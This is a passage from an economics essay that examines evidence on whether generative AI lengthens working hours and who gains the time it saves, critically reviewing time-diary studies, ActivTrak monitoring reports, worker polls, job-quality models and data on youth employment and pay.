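If higher productivity explains the longer hours, hours and pay should both rise where AI complements people's work. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of net complementarity was associated with 2.8 more hours of work a week and about 18% higher hourly pay. Within occupations, the differences were only 1.3 hours and 2.3%, so most of the pay gap is between occupations.

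This is a weak test of complementarity. The GPT model labelled 77% of the pairs as complements, so an occupation with high exposure usually has high complementarity too. The hourly pay of salaried people is also uncertain, because it depends on the hours they say they usually work. Those hours may leave out unpaid evenings, as the Danish records do.

To test the effect of monitoring, Jiang and colleagues used the move to remote work in 2020. For 65 occupations that people could do from home, they had a GPT model rate how much AI could help an employer direct, evaluate and discipline the people doing each task. Bookkeeping clerks score near the top of this measure, and clergy near the bottom. After 2020, a rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the measure was associated with 2.2 more hours of work a week.

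Self-employed people have no boss to monitor them, so the same measure shouldn't predict their hours. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect for them, but they had only 644 diaries. The confidence interval extends roughly 20 hours in either direction, and the 2.2 hours found for employees is well within it. The pandemic also changed office jobs in many ways besides monitoring.

The evidence on bargaining power is better. The table shows how many extra hours went with the same increase in net complementarity in different local job markets.

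| Measure of workers' bargaining power | Extra hours where it is weaker | Extra hours where it is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs spread across many employers | 1.55 | 0.8 |
| Many vacancies for each existing job | 2.05 | −0.85 |

The difference in the first row is only marginally significant, but the one in the second row is clear. Complementarity didn't lengthen the working week where employers had the most vacancies, even though employers who can't fill their vacancies have good reason to ask existing staff to stay late.

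Jiang and colleagues write in their abstract that workdays grew most in "competitive" labour markets, which is confusing because they mean markets where workers have little power. Hours grew less where employers compete for workers.

They found a similar but weaker pattern among firms that can set their own prices. When competition forces a firm to pass its savings on to customers, it has less to share with its staff.

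Employment in exposed occupations didn't fall over the period, so having fewer colleagues probably doesn't explain longer hours either. Staff in these occupations rated their employers about 0.03 points out of 5 lower on the review site Glassdoor, both overall and for work-life balance. That gives no sign that AI had made their jobs easier, but the difference is very small.

### Fifteen extra hours for each user

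The 3.75 hours is an average over everyone in the more exposed occupations, including people who had never opened ChatGPT. Suppose a quarter of these workers used AI in 2023, nobody in the less exposed occupations did, and only users worked longer. Users would then have worked 3.75 ÷ 0.25 = 15 more hours a week on average. Accountants in Sweeney and Summers's study worked about 14 extra hours a week in their busy season, and AI users would have had to work about that much extra all year.

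A quarter is probably too high for 2023. Bick, Blandin and Deming ran their survey in August 2024, after the diaries end. They surveyed more than 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, and about 28% of those with jobs used generative AI at work, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Only about one in nine used it every workday. Use was presumably lower a year earlier, though higher in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 33% of organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023, but an organisation can count as an adopter even if few of its staff use it.

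Extra work for people who don't use AI could account for part of the 3.75 hours. But only about 4% of Danish non-users reported any extra work, so the effect would have to be far stronger in the United States to explain much.

The lower end of the confidence interval, an average rise of 0.9 hours, is more believable. If the whole rise came from the quarter of workers who use AI, it would be 3.6 hours for each user. The diaries are therefore compatible with a moderate effect of AI, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

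Other changes could have lengthened exposed workers' hours in 2023. Jiang and colleagues adjusted for anything that affected a whole state or industry that year, but this would not remove the effect of a change that applied to accountants but not lorry drivers at the same company, such as a new rule about coming into the office. Hours would also rise if fewer people in exposed occupations were out of work or on holiday on their diary day.

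A comparison of only two years can't show whether exposed workers' hours were already rising before ChatGPT. Running the same test on 2018 and 2019 would help, because a similar rise then could not be due to ChatGPT. Diaries from 2024 and 2025 would be even more useful, because far more people used AI by then. If AI caused the rise, the gap between exposed workers and others should have grown.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results aren't conclusive, because their records miss unpaid hours. But 3.75 hours is more than a tenth of the average American work week in the diaries. If AI added that much work in Denmark too, nearly all of it would have to be unpaid for the records to miss it.

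### What ActivTrak compared with what

ActivTrak sells software that records which programs and websites employees use. These records provide far more data than any time-use survey and don't depend on employees remembering what they did the day before. For its March report, ActivTrak (2026) analysed 443 million hours of activity by 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations between 2023 and 2025.

The figure that got the most attention was a 104% increase in time spent on email after people started using AI. Fortune (2026) reported that AI hadn't saved its users time in any category of activity. The 104% figure comes from a subset of 10,584 people at 376 companies. ActivTrak compared their activity in the 180 days before they adopted AI with the 180 days after, and the report describes no comparison group of people who didn't adopt it.

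The increases are also too large to fit easily with the rest of the report. Time in every measured category supposedly rose by at least 27%. The average employee spent 6 hours 17 minutes a day in work-related programs in 2023, and 27% more would be almost 8 hours. Yet by 2025, when 80% of employees used AI, the average had risen by only 19 minutes. Time in chat and messaging supposedly rose by 145%, but collaboration, which includes chat and messaging, rose by only 5%. Perhaps some people's records began partway through the first 180 days, for example because they had just joined the company. That would make almost everything appear to increase.

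Employees spent 0.8% of their time using AI tools in 2025, or about four minutes a day. Such brief use seems unlikely to double the time they spend on email.

The finding on focused time is more useful because it has a comparison group. According to ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), focused time fell by 9%, or 23 minutes a day, among AI users and hardly changed among non-users. But the software counts time as focused only if the person stays on one task without shifting attention, so someone who asks a chatbot about the report they are writing may lose focused time in the log even though they are still thinking only about the report. Office workers also switched programs constantly before AI. According to Vaid and Whillans's *Digital Fragmentation and Generative AI Use Across 103 Million Application Events* (2026), such switching takes up nearly a tenth of the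 work year.

The March report's best evidence of work intensification, which got less attention, is that work filled about 76% of the average workday span in 2025, up from 71% in 2023. The span fell from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes while time in work-related programs rose, leaving less of what Green called porosity. These averages cover everyone, though, so they don't show whether AI was the reason.

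Other figures in the report support the slack answer. The share of employees working well above their employer's target for productive hours fell from 12% to 7%, and the share well below the target for more than three-quarters of the year rose from 19% to 23%.

### The 90-minute gap

In the autumn, ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) reported on 9,140 workers. The company compared different people over the same months, April to September, according to Wilkins's *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (2026). Non-users' workdays averaged 7.6 hours, and heavy AI users' averaged 8.4 to 9.1. The 90 minutes is the difference between non-users and the heavy users with the longest days, so it doesn't show that anyone's day grew by that much after they started using AI.

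Wilkins describes the gap as 90 minutes more work, but some of that time may be breaks, because ActivTrak's March report uses "workday" to mean the workday span.

ActivTrak's estimates have changed a great deal from one report to the next:

| Report | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI users and non-users | Users' workdays 8 minutes longer |
| March 2026 | All employees in 2023 and in 2025 | Workdays 9 minutes shorter |
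| July 2026 | More and less advanced AI users | Most advanced users' workdays shorter |
| Autumn 2026 | Heavy AI users and non-users | Heavy users' workdays 48 to 90 minutes longer |

The 8-minute figure comes from ActivTrak (2025). The July figures come from 120,620 workers, only 2% of whom had made AI a consistent part of their workflow (ActivTrak, *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows*, 2026). In a more detailed account, ActivTrak wrote that "deep integration drives shorter workdays" and that the data contradicted fears of overwork. A few months later, it warned that AI contributes to longer days. The most advanced users in July and the heavy users in the autumn may be different kinds of people, but ActivTrak's causal language goes beyond its evidence in both reports.

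Busy people may simply be more likely to use AI. Suppose a company has 100 managers with 9.5-hour workdays and 100 clerks with 7.5-hour workdays, and AI changes nobody's hours. If 70 of the managers and 30 of the clerks use AI, the users' workdays average 8.9 hours and the non-users' average 8.1. That 48-minute gap is as large as the smallest one in the autumn report.

ActivTrak could reduce this problem with data it already has. It could compare how workdays changed for people who started using AI in 2026 and for people in the same jobs at the same companies who didn't. It could also count only active time, excluding breaks.

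ActivTrak has a commercial interest in these results. In its March press release, the company warns that most employers lack reliable data on how AI affects their staff's work, and it sells such data. Its customers are also unusual employers, since all of them monitor their staff. If Jiang and colleagues are right that monitoring lengthens the week, people at these companies may respond to AI differently from people whose managers can't see when they log off.

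### Polls by software companies

In October 2026, the time-tracking company Hubstaff commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 46% of AI users said they had to handle more work after they started using it, while 26% put the time they saved into extra tasks. The 46% figure is well above the roughly 30% of public-sector AI users who reported higher expectations, and office workers in private companies may well face more pressure.

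Research by the video-meeting company Zoom suggests the opposite. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, 2026) reports that workers used AI to save about 30 minutes a day, which some spent on errands or exercise. Both polls could be accurate, because a worker whose manager has added an hour of tasks still has half an hour for the gym if AI saves an hour and a half.

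Managers may have more freedom than their staff to keep the time AI saves them. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) describes a poll in which bosses said AI had shortened their day, but most ordinary workers disagreed. Bosses also said AI had become an issue in staff appraisals, which gives employees a reason to use it even when it saves them no time.

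## Who receives the gains from saved time

The time AI saves can benefit workers, employers or customers. Suppose AI saves an accountant four hours a week. The accountant could leave early on Fridays, work at an easier pace or get a raise. The firm could assign the accountant another client and keep the extra fee as profit. The firm's clients could also pay less, or get a more careful tax return for the same price.

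Suh and Oh describe another possible gain, which wouldn't appear in hours, pay or output. Workers who hand drudgery to AI can spend more of the same working day on tasks they find fulfilling. In Suh and Oh's Korean survey, the share of time spent on such tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others.

### The same four hours under different kinds of pay

A salary of $80,000 for 2,000 hours a year is $40 an hour. If the employer adds duties that take four extra hours a week, the employee works 200 more hours over 50 weeks and earns $36.36 an hour. Restoring the $40 rate would require a 10% raise, to $88,000. If the employee instead takes four hours a week off, pay per hour rises to $44.44.

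Early evidence suggests that a 10% raise is unlikely. By the highest Danish estimate of wage pass-through, the average chatbot user's raise was about 0.2%, or $160 on an $80,000 salary. At that salary, an employee who works the same 2,000 hours at a faster pace still earns about $40 an hour, but for harder work.

A worker paid $40 an hour who finishes her week's work four hours early and goes home loses $160, so she has a good reason to slow down or ask for more work. But her employer can't lengthen her week without paying her for the extra hours.

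When a firm bills by the hour, the customer may get the whole gain. A law firm that charges $300 an hour bills $3,000 for a ten-hour contract review. If AI cuts the review to four hours, the bill falls to $1,200, unless the firm raises its rate or switches to a fixed fee. A lawyer with an annual target for billable hours then has to review two and a half times as many contracts to meet it.

Self-employed people keep all the time they save, at least until their clients expect lower prices. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancers in Kenya, found that about 10% of responses emphasised using AI solely to look for work, for example by drafting proposals and cover letters. Freelancers earn nothing for this time, so saving it is a clear gain. But widespread use of AI could also replace the tasks that clients pay for.

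Some freelancers have lost income. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In other research on freelancers, demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

### When adequate work becomes easier

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026, IZA Discussion Paper 18574) presents a model in which AI can make people more productive and still leave them with worse jobs. In the model, an employer can see whether work is good but not how much effort went into it. A careful worker expends effort c_H and always produces good work, while one who does the minimum expends only c_L and produces good work with probability q.

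To get careful work, the employer pays a wage w only when the result is good. The worker will then take care if

w − c_H ≥ qw − c_L, which means w ≥ (c_H − c_L)/(1 − q).

The job must also be at least as attractive as the worker's best alternative, worth u, so w must be at least u + c_H. The employer pays whichever amount is larger. Fahn and colleagues call this a good job. The employer can instead pay a flat u + c_L and accept minimal effort, which they call a bad job.

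Their central assumption is that AI reduces the cost of adequate work by more than the cost of careful work. Suppose good work is worth 100 and minimal effort produces it 80% of the time. AI cuts the cost of careful work from 20 to 19 and the cost of minimal effort from 10 to 7. The lowest wage that makes care worthwhile then rises from 50 (10/0.2) to 60 (12/0.2). The table shows what the employer would choose for workers with different alternatives.

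| Worker's best alternative | Job offered | Pay | Employer's average profit | Worker's pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, before AI | Good | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 25, with AI | Bad | 32 | 48 | 25 |
| 35, before AI | Good | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| 35, with AI | Good | 60 | 40 | 41 |
| 45, before AI | Good | 65 | 35 | 45 |
| 45, with AI | Good | 64 | 36 | 45 |

The worker with the weakest alternative loses, and so does that worker's employer, who saves 18 on pay but loses 20 in output. Keeping the old wage of 50 wouldn't help, because with AI the worker would be better off making minimal effort (33) than taking care (31). The employer would rather not have AI, but can't easily stop people from quietly using a chatbot. The worker with an alternative worth 35 gains more than their employer loses. The employer of the worker with the best alternative keeps the small saving.

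Bad jobs in this model are easier as well as worse paid, so the model predicts less effort rather than work intensification. It also predicts that people with few alternatives will receive less incentive pay for the same tasks, and that pay gaps within their jobs will narrow. Growing bonuses or widening pay gaps among these workers would be evidence against the model, as would experiments in which AI made careful work easier by at least as much as it did adequate work.

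The model also assumes that employers dictate the terms, can't verify effort and can't fine workers for bad results. Better monitoring could reverse its conclusion. If new software caught careless work half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the wage needed to make careful work worthwhile for the worker would fall from 60 to 24, although the employer would still have to match the worker's next-best option.

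### Unpaid time on enjoyable tasks

Some people work extra hours because they like part of the job, like the insurance employee who kept refining his spreadsheets. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models jobs with several tasks, where a weak result on one reduces the value of the rest. An employer can either set one price for the whole job or pay for a minimum number of hours on each task. Workers can still add unpaid time to the tasks they enjoy.

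The unpaid time doesn't save the employer money, because both ways of paying cost the same in wages if they can produce the same division of time between tasks. But a paid minimum can't stop a designer from spending 12 hours on illustrations when the employer wants only eight. This gives the employer a reason to automate illustration even if the designer does it well. A salary based on the whole set of tasks can remove the problem.

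In his essay for EIG, Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI for documentation and routine debugging, then spends extra time on a tool they love improving. The engineer works longer and does different things, but their hourly wage and paid hours may not change. This complicates the salary example, because someone who enjoys the four extra hours may not want $8,000 to make up for them.

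The model assumes that people freely choose to work the extra hours. Gans acknowledges that deadlines, hopes of promotion, professional norms and pressure from managers can also lead people to work them. Time diaries that recorded each task and how much people enjoyed it could help separate these explanations. If the extra hours went mostly to tasks people disliked, or disappeared when managers relaxed deadlines, enjoyment would be a poor explanation. If the argument about automation is right, employers should be more likely to automate enjoyable tasks when they pay by the hour than when they pay a salary for the whole job.

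### How designers replaced typesetters

Earlier computers shifted work from one occupation to another more than they reduced it overall. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) studied American occupations from 1980 to 2013. Average computer use in an occupation was associated with employment growth of about 1.7% a year. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers, which reduced the net association to 0.45% a year.

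Graphic designers used to draw a page, send it to typesetters and mark up what came back. Desktop publishing software let them revise the page themselves, and the number of designers grew while the number of typesetters fell. In general, well-paid jobs grew and low-paid ones declined, so workers had to learn new skills to move into the growing occupations.

Computer use was also associated with wider pay gaps within occupations, probably because the new skills were hard to acquire and only some people did so. Bessen estimates that this accounts for 45% of the growth since 1990 in the gap between the best-paid tenth of American workers and those in the middle. Fahn and colleagues expect AI to do the opposite for people with few alternatives.

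These are correlations, and a growing occupation may simply have more money for computers. A rise in an occupation's average pay, such as the rise for accounting clerks since 1980, also does not mean that everyone in it gained.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

A survey of AI users can't identify the people whom companies decided not to hire. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for reduced hiring in records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees each month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10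 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment grew. The gap for young people came mainly from reduced hiring, since young workers were not leaving exposed jobs at a higher rate. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks rather than help with them. This is the best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

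There are good reasons to doubt how much of the gap AI explains. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. That adjustment may remove the effect of another cause, such as worse education during the pandemic, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. It shows a gap of 13.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 2.2 points in a large government survey.

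Timing is another difficulty, because Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022. Once they allowed these occupations to react differently to interest rates, the launch of ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for interest rates and found nearly the same gap as without the adjustment, although their measure may poorly capture how rates affect office jobs. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is harder for Frank and colleagues to explain. Their unemployment figures also leave out many new graduates, who often can't claim benefits. However, they found from LinkedIn profiles that 2021 graduates were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT.

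Similar declines in young workers' employment have happened before. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public data to compare young workers in exposed industries with older workers and with other industries. They found a recent relative decline of about 16%, compared with 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. But in those recessions, older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs too.

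Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. This finding doesn't rule out fewer openings in exposed occupations, since a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed.

### Are senior staff taking over junior work?

An experienced analyst who used to ask a trainee for a first draft can now ask an AI agent and correct the result. The analyst's role expands, and the firm has less reason to hire a trainee. Designers took over typesetters' work in much the same way. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans shows that protecting the set of tasks in a senior job can preserve that job while eliminating the less expert job whose work AI now does.

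*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes how spreadsheets, by making calculation easier, also created new routine tasks for junior analysts, such as standardising raw data and checking complicated formulas. AI can now do much of this work, so trainees may not benefit this time.

The closest evidence comes from Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They followed 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms and identified AI adopters by their job advertisements for people to integrate generative AI. Meng and Chen report that junior hiring slowed at firms that adopted AI, but they also cite a study in which adopting Copilot was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. In Denmark, young people's employment fell no faster at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than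 at those that had not.

Nobody seems to have shown that junior hiring fell because senior roles widened. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data track people's jobs, but a job title doesn't reveal whether a senior analyst now does a trainee's tasks. To test this, researchers would need to record who does what in the same teams before and after they adopt AI, and compare them with similar teams that don't adopt it.

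### Early evidence on pay

Estimates of AI's effect on wages range from none to a large increase. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, estimated that ChatGPT raised average weekly earnings in the more exposed occupations by $89 in 2010 prices, or over $4,600 a year. They found little change in unemployment. They compared these occupations with less exposed ones, giving the most weight to those whose earnings had previously followed a similar path.

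That estimate is probably too high. Average earnings rise when firms hire fewer low-paid beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. In April 2024, the survey also changed how it recorded very high earnings. Until then, it listed anyone earning more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly that. Afterwards, it used the average for the top 3% of earners. Exposed occupations tend to be better paid, so unless the researchers corrected for the change, it would have raised recorded earnings more in those occupations than in others. The sharpest increases appeared in 2024 and 2025.

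Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. For older new hires, starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime and shares, so these figures could leave out a large part of any gain for highly paid staff, and they can't be used to test Fahn and colleagues' prediction about incentive pay.

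Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings even in occupations with flexible pay, so it is less likely that Danish pay stayed the same only because employers were slow to adjust it. Some workers may have received small raises, but these studies give little reason to think that most people with heavier workloads have been paid more for the extra work.

### Taking the savings as time off

The economist Alex Tabarrok points out in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) that a three-day week and 40% unemployment can involve the same reduction in work. If 100 people go from five days a week to three, they work a total of 300 days a week instead of 500. The total is the same if 60 of them keep working five days and 40 have no job. The two cases differ in who gets the free time and who gets the income.

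A four-day week at full pay raises hourly pay by 25%, so an employer needs 25% more output per hour to break even. Workers must do 40 hours of work in 32, a time saving of 20%. The average savings of 3% to 4% in the Danish and Korean surveys are far too small for that. Scientists who saved nearly seven hours a week came close to the required eight, and AI agents may already save some workers enough time.

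Employers can shorten the working week without AI. In a British trial in 2022, 61 organisations reduced hours for six months without cutting pay, and 56 continued afterwards. The organisations volunteered, so they were probably better suited to shorter hours than most. ChatGPT came out only as the trial was ending, so the results don't show whether AI saves enough time to allow a shorter week.

Unions and works councils could bargain for time off before staff start using a new system. German works councils, which represent employees within a company, have legal rights to be consulted and to share in some decisions about workplace technology. But the two sides can't always reach an agreement. In the numerical example of Fahn and colleagues' model, if the worker's alternative to the job is worth 21, AI raises the employer's profit by 2 and leaves the worker worse off by 9. The employer gains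 too little to compensate the worker, so a worker who could veto AI would do so.

Agreements that mention AI may not give workers any of the time it saves. The 2023 contract between Hollywood writers and studios restricted how studios could use AI, mainly to protect writers' pay and credits. To turn saved time into time off, an agreement would need to limit workloads as well as hours, because otherwise an employer could ask for five days' work in four.

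### Lower prices and new kinds of work

Some economists would rather let the gains reach people through cheaper services and new jobs than through a shorter work week. A shorter week helps the people who already have the job, while a lower price helps everyone who buys the service, including people who couldn't afford it before.

Suppose a firm has ten accountants, each paid $80,000 a year, who serve 2,000 clients. If AI saves each accountant four hours a week, the firm saves 40 hours, or one full-time job. It could give all ten a 36-hour week, or it could leave the next vacancy unfilled and cut each client's annual fee by $40. Clients would probably prefer the lower fee, but the firm would then have one fewer job. It would need a tenth accountant again only if it attracted about 11% more clients.

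Customers may not get the $40 either. If the firm has little competition, its owners can leave the fee unchanged and take the $80,000 as profit.

New jobs can make up for lost ones. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that new kinds of work pay more because they create demand for scarce expertise. Building factories in the United States during the Second World War seems to have helped local people move into better-paid work that required more expertise. There is also little historical evidence that machines automatically lead to short working hours. Econlib's *AI, Technology, and Work* cites the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that automation would let people work three hours a day. Most full-time employees still work more than twice that, and people have taken much of the gain as higher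 incomes and cheaper goods.

This is a good argument against making shorter hours the only goal, but the new work doesn't help everyone who loses out. It pays more because few people can do it, so a displaced typesetter or an unhired trainee may need years of training to benefit.
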